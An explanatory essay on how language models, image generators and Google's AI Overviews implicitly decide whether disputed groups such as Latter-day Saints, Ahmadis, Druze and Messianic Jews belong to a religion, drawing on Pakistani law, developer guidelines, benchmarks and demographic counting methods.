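# Who counts as a member of a religion in AI-generated lists, statistics, labels and images

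## How can a list or a number say who belongs to a religion?

Several religious communities are disputed groups, meaning that they describe themselves as Christian, Muslim or Jewish but some members of that religion, or a government, reject the description. For example, members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whom many people call Mormons, consider themselves Christians, but some Protestants and Catholics disagree. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to deal with these disputes when a user asks directly whether a group belongs to a religion. They also have to deal with them when a user asks for something, such as a table of the world's religions, that requires either including or excluding the group.

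If a student asks for a list of Christian denominations in the United States, the list either includes the Latter-day Saints or omits them. If a journalist asks how many Americans in every hundred are Christian, the answer also depends on whether Latter-day Saints count. Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* links to the polling organisation's figure of 62, which includes two Latter-day Saints, so anyone who thinks that Latter-day Saints are not Christians ought to say 60.

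A librarian asks a model to label a thousand books by religion, including a commentary on the Book of Mormon. The label that book gets depends largely on which labels are available. According to BYU Studies, a journal at the Latter-day Saints' own university, Pew's survey data sort denominations into families and families into traditions, and the Latter-day Saints have their own tradition, alongside "Protestant" and "Jewish". A model using that scheme can label the book without using the word "Christian", but a model that has to choose between "Christian" and "other" must decide whether the word applies. A similar question arises when an illustrator asks an image generator for twelve scenes of Christian worship, each from a different church. Twelve scenes are enough to include a Latter-day Saint congregation, and the generator either includes one or shows only other churches.

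None of the four users asked whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. A model's reply to that question would be a direct answer, and a direct answer that reports several positions without endorsing any is a hedged answer. The users instead asked for a list, a count, a label and a picture. These are indirect tasks, meaning requests for something else that a model cannot fulfill without including or excluding the group. That unstated inclusion or exclusion is an implicit verdict. A mismatch is a difference between a model's direct answer and its implicit verdict on the same group. Some mismatches are more severe than others. Answering "yes, they are Christians" and then filing them under "other religions" is a contradiction. A hedged answer followed by that same filing is only a loss of neutrality, as it would be if they were filed under Christianity.

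Textbook writers faced the same problem long before chatbots did. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Must You Believe in the Trinity to Be a Christian?* reports that a 2007 Danish school textbook, *World Religions in Denmark*, described the Witnesses as a Christian minority. A bishop of the Danish National Church severely criticised its author, the sociologist of religion Annika Hvithamar, for including them, because they deny the Trinity, the doctrine that God is one being in three persons. Hvithamar applied a different rule in her reply, pointing to the reasons people give when asked why they consider themselves Christians.

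### Five rules for deciding who belongs

A membership criterion is a rule for deciding who belongs to a religion. Five criteria account for most of the disagreement: self-identification (people belong to the religion they say they belong to), doctrine, descent, law, and recognition by other members.

Demographers mostly use self-identification. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* counts as Christian anyone who identifies as one, whether or not that person holds orthodox beliefs or goes to church. This method is practical because researchers can ask one survey question and don't need to examine anyone's theology. The bishop's rule was based on doctrine, so it requires someone to say which beliefs are essential.

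Israel's population register shows how a count based on descent can differ from one based on self-identification. According to Pew, the register counts as Jews only people who meet the criteria of halakhah (Jewish religious law), meaning children of Jewish mothers and converts whose conversion the authorities recognise. It may therefore include some people who do not consider themselves Jewish by religion, and it leaves out some Israelis who do, so neither criterion is simply stricter than the other. Pew generally counts people by self-identification but takes its Israeli figures from this register, so a single table can use more than one criterion.

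The Institute for Religious Research's *Is Mormonism Christian?*, written by evangelical critics of the Latter-day Saint church, asks whether that church is an authentic form of Christianity, one that teaches the essential truths of the gospel. It sets aside whether the church is part of the world religion called Christianity, in the sense that any group professing faith in Christ is. A reader could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A bare heading such as "Branches of Christianity" doesn't show which question its compiler had in mind.

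### The disputed groups

Joseph Smith founded the Latter-day Saint movement in the United States around 1830. *Are “Mormons” Christian?* (2016), by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, responds to three objections to the church's claim to be Christian. The first is that its members reject the creeds of later Christianity, and the church replies that those creeds mixed the original faith with Greek philosophy. The second is that it descends from none of the historic churches. The church says it is a restoration of the first church and was never meant to reform an existing one. The third is that it has additional scriptures, including the Book of Mormon. The church answers that nothing in the Bible closes the canon, and that Catholics and Protestants also rely on authorities outside the biblical text.

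The Catholic Church has ruled on a narrower question, whether baptism by the Latter-day Saints is valid. In its *Response to a 'Dubium' on the validity of baptism* (2001), the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith answered "Negative". Ladaria (2001) explained the reasoning in *The Question of the Validity of Baptism*. The rite uses water correctly, and its formula names the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit much as the Catholic one does. But on Ladaria's account, Latter-day Saints take those names to mean three gods who form one divinity, so the person performing the rite cannot intend what the Catholic Church intends by it.

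The ruling changed the Church's practice. In the nineteenth century, the Church had presumed such baptisms valid. It had also long accepted baptisms despite doctrinal error, even those of the Arians, whose understanding of the Trinity it considered false. Ladaria also wrote that the ruling is not a judgment on the members themselves. Grondin (2022) concludes in *Why Are Some Groups Not Considered Christian?* that the Church accepts as Christian only communities with valid baptism, a claim that goes well beyond the text of the ruling.

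Ordinary believers do not necessarily follow either position. In a poll that Heimlich (2007) summarised for Pew in *Mormonism Not a Christian Religion*, 52% of Americans called Mormonism a Christian religion and 31% said it was not. Among white evangelicals, 45% said it was not and 40% said it was. Among white non-Hispanic Catholics, 59% said that Mormons are Christians, six years after the Vatican's ruling on baptism. The figures are old, but they suggest that "recognition by other members" is a poor yes-or-no test, because the answer depends on which members are asked and on whether their clergy or a pollster asks them.

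The Jehovah's Witnesses movement began in nineteenth-century America with the Bible teacher Charles Taze Russell. Patheos' *Are Jehovah's Witnesses "Christian"?* (2015) reports both sides of the dispute over whether its members are Christians. The Witnesses say they are proud to be called Christians, follow Jesus' teachings and pray in his name. They also say that every other group using the label is badly wrong about him. Their critics reply that people who deny that Jesus is God have given up the central Christian belief. RE:Online, a British religious-education site, calls the Witnesses "non-Trinitarian Christians", which counts them as Christians while acknowledging the doctrinal difference their critics point to.

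**Ahmadis.** Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded the Ahmadiyya movement in British India in 1889 and said he was the Messiah and Mahdi Muslims expect near the end of time. Ahmadis accept the Quran and pray towards Mecca. Most other Muslims believe Muhammad was the last prophet and regard recognizing a later one as heresy. According to Amnesty International (2021), Ahmadis answer that their founder brought no new divine law to replace the Quran, so following him does not diminish Muhammad's status. A smaller branch, based in Lahore, broke away in 1914, partly over whether Ahmad had been a prophet at all.

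**Druze.** The Druze faith grew out of Shia Islam in eleventh-century Egypt, and most Druze now live in Syria, Lebanon and Israel. They are a less clear example of a disputed group than the others, because many Druze regard their faith as a separate religion while others place it within Islam. Lebanon's power-sharing system gives Druze deputies seats in the Muslim half of parliament, whereas Israel's register, as Pew describes it, has a Druze category separate from the Muslim one. A model that lists the Druze under Islam may contradict what many of them say about themselves.

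**Messianic Jews.** Messianic Jews believe that Jesus is the Messiah and consider themselves Jews, often by birth as well as by practice. The main branches of Judaism treat that belief as Christian. In 1989, Israel's Supreme Court similarly held that Messianic Jews could not immigrate as Jews under the Law of Return. But on the usual reading of Jewish law (halakhah), the child of a Jewish mother remains a Jew whatever he or she later believes.

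Some people of Jewish descent lack recognised status as Jews, typically because their father is Jewish but their mother is not. Orthodox authorities require them to convert. Since 1983, the American Reform movement has accepted a child whose mother or father is Jewish, provided the child grows up with a Jewish identity. Israel's Law of Return lets children and grandchildren of Jews settle there, so the state can admit someone because of Jewish ancestry and then decline to register them as a Jew.

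### Pakistan, where the dispute has legal force

In most countries, a wrong guess about any of these groups causes offence at worst. But Pakistani law classifies Ahmadis as non-Muslims, and they can be imprisoned for calling themselves Muslims.

Pakistan at first avoided defining who was a Muslim. Canopy Forum's *Defining a Muslim* (2025) describes how religious parties campaigned in the 1950s to remove the foreign minister, Zafrullah Khan, who was an Ahmadi. Riots followed, and the resulting commission of inquiry warned in its Munir Report against trying to define a Muslim. The drafters of the 1956 constitution followed this advice, although they reserved the presidency for Muslims.

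Parliament reversed course on 7 September 1974, in a sitting recorded in the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Assembly Debates* (1974). The *Constitution (Second Amendment) Act, 1974* (1974) added a test of belief to Article 260. Under this test, a person is not a Muslim for legal purposes if they do not believe in the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, claim to be a prophet after him, or recognise such a claimant "as a Prophet or religious reformer". The words "religious reformer" cover even followers who deny that Mirza Ghulam Ahmad was a prophet. The Act also amended Article 106, which reserved seats in the provincial assemblies for Christians, Hindus and other minorities. It added both Ahmadi branches by name to this list of non-Muslim communities, which settled their status as firmly as the definition did.

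A 1985 presidential order rewrote Pakistan's constitutional test of who is a Muslim. *The Constitution of Pakistan* now defines "Muslim" by belief and "non-Muslim" with a list that includes Ahmadis alongside Christians, Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists, Parsis and Bahais. An Ahmadi can therefore no longer avoid being classed as non-Muslim by disputing what the belief test means.

The Government of Pakistan's *Ordinance No. XX of 1984* (1984), which General Zia-ul-Haq issued on 26 April 1984, added sections 298B and 298C to the Penal Code. Section 298B forbids Ahmadis to call their place of worship a *masjid* (mosque) or their call to prayer *azan*. Section 298C applies to any Ahmadi who "directly or indirectly, poses himself as Muslim", calls his faith Islam or preaches it, in words or "by visible representations". The maximum penalty under each is three years in prison and a fine. The drafters evidently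 understood that people can claim membership by implication, through a word for a building or through a picture, and they banned implied claims as well as stated ones. Both sections cover only what Ahmadis themselves say and do, not a foreign encyclopedia that lists them as Muslims, though the Ordinance also extended Pakistan's press law to publications containing the kind of material the sections prohibit.

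Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the Ordinance in 1993, according to Dawn's *Minorities as citizens*, and the authorities still enforce it. In July 2025, police in Gujranwala arrested a man for handing out free food on the holy day of Ashura. The complaint accused him of "speaking and acting like a Muslim", according to Dawn's *Ahmadi man in Gujranwala arrested in blasphemy case for distributing free food*. In a case that investigators opened in 2019, a Lahore court sentenced another man to three years under section 298C alone, based on chat screenshots from other defendants' phones, according to UA.News' *Lahore court sentences two Ahmadi community members in hate speech case*, which relays Dawn's reporting. The definition also applies in civil law. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that a Lahore judge applied Article 260(3) to an inheritance and held that a non-Muslim cannot inherit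 from a Muslim.

### From written disputes to a model's output

The text that language models learn from contains all of these positions, in constitutions, survey tables, church essays and the replies to them. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which token comes next in existing text, and further training pushes it towards replies that human or automated raters score highly. When the model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability, the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. If a half-finished list of churches had a 30% chance (an invented number) of going on to include the Latter-day Saints, about three runs in ten would include them, with no change in the model or the request. A single list is therefore weak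 evidence of what the model usually does. Rewording the request changes the probabilities, because every earlier word feeds into the calculation, so asking for "denominations" may produce a different list from asking for "branches", and a question in Urdu may produce a different list from the same question in English. Image generators also vary, because they commonly start each picture from random noise.

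An implicit verdict also differs from a stereotype. If an image generator draws every Muslim man with a long beard and a robe, it misrepresents a clean-shaven engineer in Jakarta, but his being a Muslim is not in dispute. Showing more variety among undisputed Muslims would correct the stereotype, but it would not resolve whether to include Ahmadis, which depends on somebody choosing a membership criterion.

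A group's absence from a list is weak evidence that the model classifies it as outside the religion. A short list of the branches of Islam may omit Ahmadis because the model classifies them as non-Muslim, or because they are few and less readily produced as examples (psychologists call this low typicality). The same list may well omit the Ibadis of Oman, whom few Muslims would exclude from Islam. Placing Ahmadis under "Islam" or "other religions" is stronger evidence, because lack of space is a much less likely explanation.

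## What do AI systems say when asked directly who belongs?

Checking whether a model's implicit judgements about who belongs to a religion contradict its direct answers starts with its replies to plain questions such as "Are Mormons Christian?" and "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" The companies that build models publish rules for handling contested questions. These rules show what replies the companies want, but they indicate less reliably what replies users get. The evidence here on actual replies comes from a few studies of related religious questions and from a long-running dispute over whom Google names as the caliph of Islam.

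### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

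According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively is still one of the stronger defaults in the revised Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what would please them. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes the rule the same way and adds that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

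In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a new example from the spec in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply reports what supporters and critics think of the decision, and the bad one slants the news towards Democrats. By the same reasoning, an AI system asked whether Latter-day Saints are Christians should give the same answer to a user who has mentioned going to a Baptist church as to a user who is a Latter-day Saint.

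In an earlier version of the Spec, dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained the objectivity rule by type of question. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally lay out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly, make the strongest case for each, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

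"Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" doesn't fit neatly into these types. A model can answer several related questions with plain facts: Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, the Catholic Church does not accept their baptism, and Pakistani law classes Ahmadis as non-Muslims. The original question remains open because it doesn't specify a criterion for membership, and no evidence about what Latter-day Saints believe can determine which criterion to use. A hedged answer can therefore be completely accurate, provided it identifies who holds each position and which criterion they apply.

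The instruction about proportion is harder to follow, because the model has to decide whose acceptance counts. In the 2007 poll described earlier, most Americans called Mormonism Christian, while white evangelicals leaned slightly the other way. A model would give more space to "yes" if it went by national opinion, and slightly more to "no" if it went by evangelical opinion. The problem is worse for Ahmadis, whose own view might get one sentence at the end if the model went by opinion among the world's Muslims. OpenAI partly offset this with a separate instruction to provide proper cultural context for less mainstream religious traditions and to represent them with respect. Its example was about jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved reply explains why communities value jirgas and also reports criticism of them, while the rejected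 reply recommends replacing them with modern courts.

In the 2025 version of its guidelines, OpenAI told its models not to refuse to discuss polarising topics, calling refusal a form of agenda in itself because silence endorses the status quo. Its example was the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the approved reply describes what happened and mentions that China censors it. A comparable reply about Ahmadis would explain the religious dispute and mention that Pakistan punishes them for calling themselves Muslims.

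Some of the 2025 examples also affect how much a researcher can learn from a direct answer. In one, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "yes". If a model did the same when someone demanded a one-word answer about the Latter-day Saints, a researcher could learn almost nothing from its "yes" about how it classifies them elsewhere. In another example, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and OpenAI approved two replies. In the first, the model says it has no opinions but can present various perspectives. In the second, it summarises both sides and asks what the user thinks. Both replies are hedged, but only the second has content a researcher could compare with a list or a label.

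Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can change the default. In the 2025 version, a developer who told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action would get a plain "No" to that same question, and OpenAI acknowledged that the end user may not know about the instruction. An evangelical publisher could presumably use the same model to build a Bible-study assistant that answers "no" when asked whether Latter-day Saints are Christian, and a Latter-day Saint publisher could build one that answers "yes". So a screenshot of a chatbot's answer is hard to interpret without knowing which product it came from and what instructions the developer gave.

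National law may also cause answers to vary. In its 2025 text, OpenAI promised that localisation would not override the objectivity rule in its own consumer products, except where legal compliance required it. It also promised to be open about significant changes made because of local laws, especially where they could affect people's fundamental human rights. Mowshowitz reports that the section containing these commitments, the "red-line principles", did not change in October 2026. The commitments therefore allow OpenAI to answer a question about Ahmadis differently in Pakistan if the law requires it, but OpenAI must disclose that it does so.

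OpenAI's 2025 rules covered more than direct questions. They barred the model from steering users "either directly or indirectly" in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of certain viewpoints. A list of Christian churches that leaves out the Latter-day Saints might be an omission of that kind, but the rule is about agendas, and a model can leave out a church without having one.

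### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz writes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Their guidance on contested questions is similar. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to offer balanced information where reasonable people disagree, to be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold, and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also distinguished explaining a religious teaching from endorsing it, so Claude can tell a user why Latter-day Saints consider themselves the restored church of Christ without asserting that they are.

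Under either company's rules, a model asked "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" should give a hedged answer. If models follow these rules, the typical mismatch for a disputed group will be a loss of neutrality. An outright contradiction could occur only if the model broke its developer's rule, or if a user or developer asked it to take a side.

### Hedging and refusal on nearby religious questions

Three studies are relevant to how models hedge or refuse when the subject is religion, but none included a question about a disputed group's membership.

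FiqhQA, a benchmark from August 2025, tests models on Islamic legal rulings, sorted by the four main Sunni schools of law. It scores both accuracy and abstention, which means declining to answer when the model is likely to be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was the most accurate, but Google's Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar, were better at abstaining. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Abstaining on a ruling also differs from hedging about whether Latter-day Saints are Christian, because a model that abstains lacks knowledge, while one that hedges may have every relevant fact. The language gap is a reason to ask whether Ahmadis are Muslim in Urdu and Arabic as well as English.

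In 2025 The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical advocacy organisation, published a benchmark that graded chatbots' answers to basic religious questions by how well they matched what the organisation regards as sound Christian teaching. It criticised "all sides" answers, which survey what different religions and sceptics think. An organisation that exists to promote one set of answers will naturally mark neutral ones down, so its scores do not measure accuracy. They do show that models were giving hedged answers on religion in 2025, and that a believer can see a reply OpenAI would approve as a failure.

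*Divine LLaMAs*, a 2024 study now mainly of historical interest, asked models which emotions followers of different religions would feel in given situations. The models refused much more often when the follower was Jewish or Muslim, and they described religions common in the United States and Europe with more nuance than Hinduism or Buddhism. If refusals are still uneven, a model might freely discuss whether Latter-day Saints are Christians but decline to discuss whether Ahmadis are Muslims. A researcher who saw only the second reply could mistake a general tendency to refuse questions about Islam for a position on Ahmadis.

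### Who is the caliph of Islam?

Google's answers about the caliph show what can happen when a question assumes the disputed point. "Caliph" is the title of those who claimed to succeed Muhammad as leader of the Muslim community. Various dynasties held it, and the Ottoman caliphate ended in 1924. Muslims in general do not recognize any living person as caliph. The main Ahmadi branch, however, has its own caliph, Mirza Masroor Ahmad, whom it elected in April 2003 and who is based in the United Kingdom. Calling him the caliph of Islam, without qualification, treats Ahmadis as Muslims and puts their leader at the head of all other Muslims.

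The fullest account is *Google's AI Search Has Struggled With One Religious Question for Years*, by the reporter Irfan Ahmad (2026) for the website Digital Information World. In December 2020, users complained on Google's help forum that a search for "present caliph of Islam" prominently displayed Masroor Ahmad. More than 150 people clicked a button to say they had the same question. Some commenters attacked Ahmadis, while others asked why Google presented a disputed claim as settled. Both camps evidently thought that a search result could confer standing. Publications linked to the Ahmadi community took it as evidence of the movement's legitimacy, and opponents ran campaigns urging people to report it.

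Within weeks, on 25 December 2020, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the government's internet regulator, announced that it had sent notices to Google and Wikipedia over content it considered sacrilegious. The material it complained about included Google's search results for the caliph of Islam and Wikipedia articles that portrayed Masroor Ahmad as a Muslim. The Wikipedia complaint was about who counts as a Muslim, and it targeted an encyclopedia's description rather than anything an Ahmadi in Pakistan had said. The authority threatened legal action if the companies did not remove the material.

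Wikipedia's editors posted a notice, titled "Ahmadiyya Caliphate information", explaining that searches for "current caliph of Islam" and similar phrases may "incorrectly display" the encyclopedia's article on Masroor Ahmad. They said that Google's algorithms had misread an article about the Ahmadi caliphate and that the misinformation did not come from Wikipedia. Many users blamed Wikipedia anyway. Irfan Ahmad reports that the notice still described the problem as active in May 2026. Pakistan briefly blocked all of Wikipedia in February 2023 over allegedly sacrilegious material, and lifted the block after the prime minister intervened. Irfan Ahmad connects the block to the wider arguments about religious content but does not show that the caliph result caused it.

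#### The same question in different words

In 2024 Google expanded AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and Google displays above the ordinary search results. Between 2025 and 2026 Irfan Ahmad compared the summaries he got from different wordings of the caliph question. The searches "Who is caliph of Islam", "does Islam have a caliph today" and "current Islamic caliphate" often produced cautious summaries. These mentioned the end of the Ottoman caliphate and said that the vast majority of the world's roughly 1.9 billion Muslims recognise no single caliph, but that some groups, including Ahmadis, have their own.

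The results were different for "Present caliph of worldwide muslims" and "current caliph of global community", which in a number of cases produced a summary centred on Masroor Ahmad, covering his election, humanitarian campaigns and role as a global leader. Some summaries included the fact that mainstream Sunnis and Shias don't recognise him as a universal caliph, though sometimes only near the end, where a reader had to click "Show more" to see it. Others omitted it.

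Irfan Ahmad is only partly right to describe these as one question in different words. Ahmadis call their organisation the Ahmadiyya Muslim Community and describe Masroor Ahmad as its worldwide head. A search for "current caliph of worldwide muslim community" includes all of the group's name except "Ahmadiyya", so someone who types it might want the answer that Google gives.

*Clarification Request Regarding Current Caliph/Leader Of The Muslim World* (2026), posted under Irfan Ahmad's name on an Islamic discussion forum, quotes an AI Overview for that search. The overview accurately describes Masroor Ahmad as supreme head of "the worldwide Ahmadiyya Muslim Community". The post objects that the summary doesn't make its scope clear, but the answer is less wrong than the post suggests, because the word "Ahmadiyya" limits the scope for readers who know what it means. The main problem is that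 the user asked about the Muslim community worldwide, and the overview described a different, much smaller body and did not indicate the change. A reader who had never heard of Ahmadis could easily conclude that Muslims have a caliph and that he lives in Britain.

#### Why Google might keep finding the same man

Irfan Ahmad suggests that the cause lies in entity matching. An entity is an identifiable thing, such as a person, place or organisation. Google keeps a large database called the Knowledge Graph, which records entities and the connections between them, and has described its purpose as understanding "things, not strings". When someone searches for "the president of France", the system looks for pages with those words, but it also identifies the phrase as referring to an office, finds the person connected to that office, and brings up information about him or her.

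For the caliph, the same steps would go roughly as follows. The system treats "current caliph" as a request for an office-holder and searches for a living person strongly linked to the word "caliph". It selects Masroor Ahmad because he has a detailed Wikipedia article, an official organisation, many pages linking his name to the title, and few living rivals. It then retrieves pages about him, and the language model summarises them. The fact that most Muslims recognise no caliph may not be prominent in those pages. A question such as "does Islam have a caliph today" is about whether anyone holds the office, so it is more likely to bring up histories of the caliphate, where that fact is prominent.

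This account fits the pattern of results, but nobody outside Google can confirm it, and Google did not respond to Irfan Ahmad's requests for comment. He lists other parts of the system that might contribute, including the ranking of pages and the safeguards meant to make summaries cautious. He also found that answers from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex sometimes began with the absence of a recognised caliph and sometimes resembled Google's. If several search engines make the same substitution, a quirk of Google's database can't be the whole explanation. Another part is probably that the web has abundant, well-organised material about the one man who currently claims the title.

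Taha Yasseri, a professor of technology and society in Dublin, told Irfan Ahmad that disagreement about religion, history or identity is often a feature of the subject rather than a flaw in the information. Systems built to give short, coherent answers reduce that disagreement to one authoritative-sounding reply, which creates an "illusion of consensus". Yasseri wants them to show disagreement, attribute each view to the people who hold it, and admit uncertainty where no consensus exists. OpenAI asks something similar of its own models. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney pointed to the systems' sources. AI developers use Wikipedia heavily because its licence permits reuse and its content is plentiful and well structured. He thinks systems that rely on consensus can lose nuance when coverage of a subject is uneven.

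The caliph question also has a faulty premise, since it assumes that the office has a holder. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A good reply to "Who is the current caliph of Islam?" would correct the premise first and then mention Masroor Ahmad as the Ahmadi caliph. But the correction "Muslims have no caliph today" leaves out millions of people who call themselves Muslims and do have one. "No caliph has general recognition among Muslims" avoids this problem, as did the more cautious of Google's summaries.

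#### How much the tests can show

Irfan Ahmad ran dozens of searches over many sessions, some of them signed out or in private browsing windows, and kept screenshots. He calls the results illustrative because Google's output varies with location, language, personalisation and date. He also discloses that he used AI tools to help draft the article.

The biggest weakness is that he didn't publish how often each wording produced each kind of answer. Suppose an AI Overview centred on Masroor Ahmad half the time (an invented figure), whatever words the user typed. Two searches with different wordings would then disagree half the time by chance alone, and someone comparing them might wrongly credit the wording. Dozens of searches make chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but without counts a reader can't tell how strongly wording affects the answers, or which words matter.

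After he contacted Google, some of the summaries became more historical and stressed that no universally recognised caliph exists. He could not tell whether Google had changed them because of his questions, had updated the system for other reasons, or had happened to produce a different answer that day.

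## Who is counted when a model says how many Christians, Muslims or Jews there are?

A paragraph about the caliph can mention the Ahmadis' own view near the end, but a single number can't show both views. Asked what share of Pakistanis are Muslim, a model will usually give one percentage, which either includes Ahmadis or leaves them out. The model repeats a figure from its training text or from a web page it has just looked up, so its answer depends on the membership criterion the census office or polling organisation used. Demographers explain their criteria in methodology chapters and footnotes, which people who quote the numbers usually omit.

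A reader who knows how the standard figures were produced can therefore work out what a model's number implies. Finding out how often models give each number would require repeated runs.

### How Pew counts the world

Pew Research Center published one of the main sets of figures in June 2025. The figures cover 201 countries and territories, where nearly everyone in the world lives, and use seven categories: Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Jews, other religions and no religion. For 2020, they show 2.3 billion Christians (28.8% of the world's population), about 2 billion Muslims (25.6%) and 14.8 million Jews (0.2%).

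Pew's researchers drew on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources, which vary in how precisely they record religion. One source might list a Southern Baptist as a Christian, and another as a Protestant, a Baptist or a Southern Baptist. Pew codes all four labels as Christian. It also relies on self-identification for people without a religion, so it counts someone who claims none as unaffiliated even if they hold religious beliefs and attend services.

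Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses call themselves Christians, so they belong in the 28.8%. A model that quotes this figure has included them, even if it hedges when asked directly whether they are Christians. The Latter-day Saint church reports more than 17 million members, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Leaving out all Latter-day Saints would lower the Christian share to about 28.6%.

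Ahmadis and Druze are harder to place. Pew's methodology doesn't mention Ahmadis. Under self-identification, an Ahmadi who tells an interviewer "I'm a Muslim" counts as one, but where a census has a separate Ahmadi category, the researchers have to decide whether to count the people in it as Muslims. The Druze have their own category in Israel's register but not among Pew's seven, so the researchers have to put them under Islam or "other religions". The methodology doesn't specify which, and it lists Baha'is, Sikhs, Zoroastrians and several others as examples of "other religions", but not the Druze.

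Totals based on self-identification also include many people who were never asked their religion. Most surveys interview only adults, so Pew often estimates children's religion by assuming they share their mother's. Some demographic surveys ask only people of reproductive age, so an older man is counted as Muslim if his wife told the interviewer she was. For five of the six Gulf monarchies, where usable data are scarce, Pew assumes that every native-born resident is Muslim. These are sensible ways to fill gaps, but they infer a person's religion from their family or country.

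Forecasts use the same categories. *The Future of the Global Muslim Population* (Diamant, 2026), which Pew published in November, projects that Muslims will grow in number by more than all other religious groups combined between 2020 and 2070. According to BusinessToday's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa*, the projection starts from 2020 censuses and surveys and has Pakistan overtaking Indonesia as the country with the most Muslims, at 461 million. The 2070 figure therefore depends on whatever rule decided who was a Muslim in Pakistan in 2020.

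### One total for the world's Jews, several criteria

Pew's count of Jews mixes several criteria. For Israel, it uses the population register's count of people who are Jewish under religious law. For the United States, it counts 5.7 million people who give Judaism as their religion. For many other countries, it uses "core" estimates by the Israeli demographer Sergio DellaPergola, which also include people who have no religion but consider themselves Jewish in some other way. The world total of 14.8 million combines these figures.

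In its earlier American surveys, Pew used a broader definition that also counted people who consider themselves Jewish by culture or family background, have a Jewish parent or a Jewish upbringing, and belong to no other religion. That definition gives 7.5 million American Jews in 2020, nearly a third more than the narrower one.

So a model that names the country with the most Jews is using a definition of who is Jewish, even if it gives no number. The narrower definition gives Israel, which had 6.8 million Jews in 2020, and the broader one gives the United States. A fair comparison would also apply the broader definition to Israel, but this may not change the order. Israel's statistics bureau groups non-Arab Christians and people with no religious classification as "others". *Israeli Demographics* (2022) puts this group at 465,000, and adding all of them would bring Israel to only about 7.3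 million.

The common remark that there are still fewer Jews than before the Holocaust is similarly sensitive. Pew compares its 2020 total with an estimated 16.6 million in 1939. If it used the broader definition for Americans, the 2020 total would rise by 1.8 million, to 16.6 million, and the gap would disappear. (The 1939 estimate has a definition of its own, so I wouldn't read much into the exact match.)

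### When the answer goes on a government form

How people identify their religion also depends on who is asking. In India, the constitution reserves some caste-based benefits for Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Christian from one of the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, may have a reason to write "Hindu" on the census. In 2012 and 2015, Pew assumed that one in ten Indian Christians did this and raised its count of Christians to compensate. Its 2025 report uses the census figures without adjustment, because nobody knows how large the undercount is or whether it is growing.

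India's 2011 census put Christians at 2.3% of the population. If one in ten Christians reported being Hindu, the real share was about 2.6% (2.3 divided by 0.9). A model that quotes the census counts those Christians as Hindus, though they might call themselves Christian in private.

The gap is much wider in Iran. According to the census, which Pew uses, more than 99% of residents are Muslim. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN) runs anonymous online surveys because it suspects that people give the state the answer the state wants. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, GAMAAN found that a considerable share of Iranians did not identify as Muslim.

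There are good reasons to be wary of both sources. GAMAAN's respondents choose to take part, so they may differ from other Iranians in ways that weighting can't correct, and no other organisation has replicated the findings. The surveys also found a surprisingly large share of Zoroastrians, followers of Iran's ancient pre-Islamic religion. Some scholars wonder whether discontented respondents were using the survey for "performing alternative identity aspirations". Pew preferred the census partly because it wanted to measure change since 2010 and GAMAAN had no surveys from around that year, so its choice doesn't show that the census is right. When a model outputs "99% of Iranians are Muslim", it is giving the share who tell their government they are Muslim, and that wording would be more accurate.

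Pakistan's census form separates Ahmadis from Muslims. The 2023 census table from the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics has one column for Muslims, with 231,686,709 people, and another headed "Qadiani/Ahmadi", with 162,684. ("Qadiani" comes from the founder's home town, and Ahmadis generally consider it an insult.) The columns follow the constitution's legal definition of a Muslim. An Ahmadi who answered "Muslim" would be describing himself as he sees himself, but he might be committing the offence of posing as a Muslim.

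The Ahmadi count is probably too low for that reason, though nobody knows by how much. It fell in all four provinces between the 2017 and 2023 censuses, according to The Friday Times' *New Census Reveals Sharp Drop In Ahmadi Numbers Across KP And Balochistan*, which connects the fall to persecution. Persecution could reduce the count by driving people abroad or by making them hide their religion, and the census can't distinguish the two.

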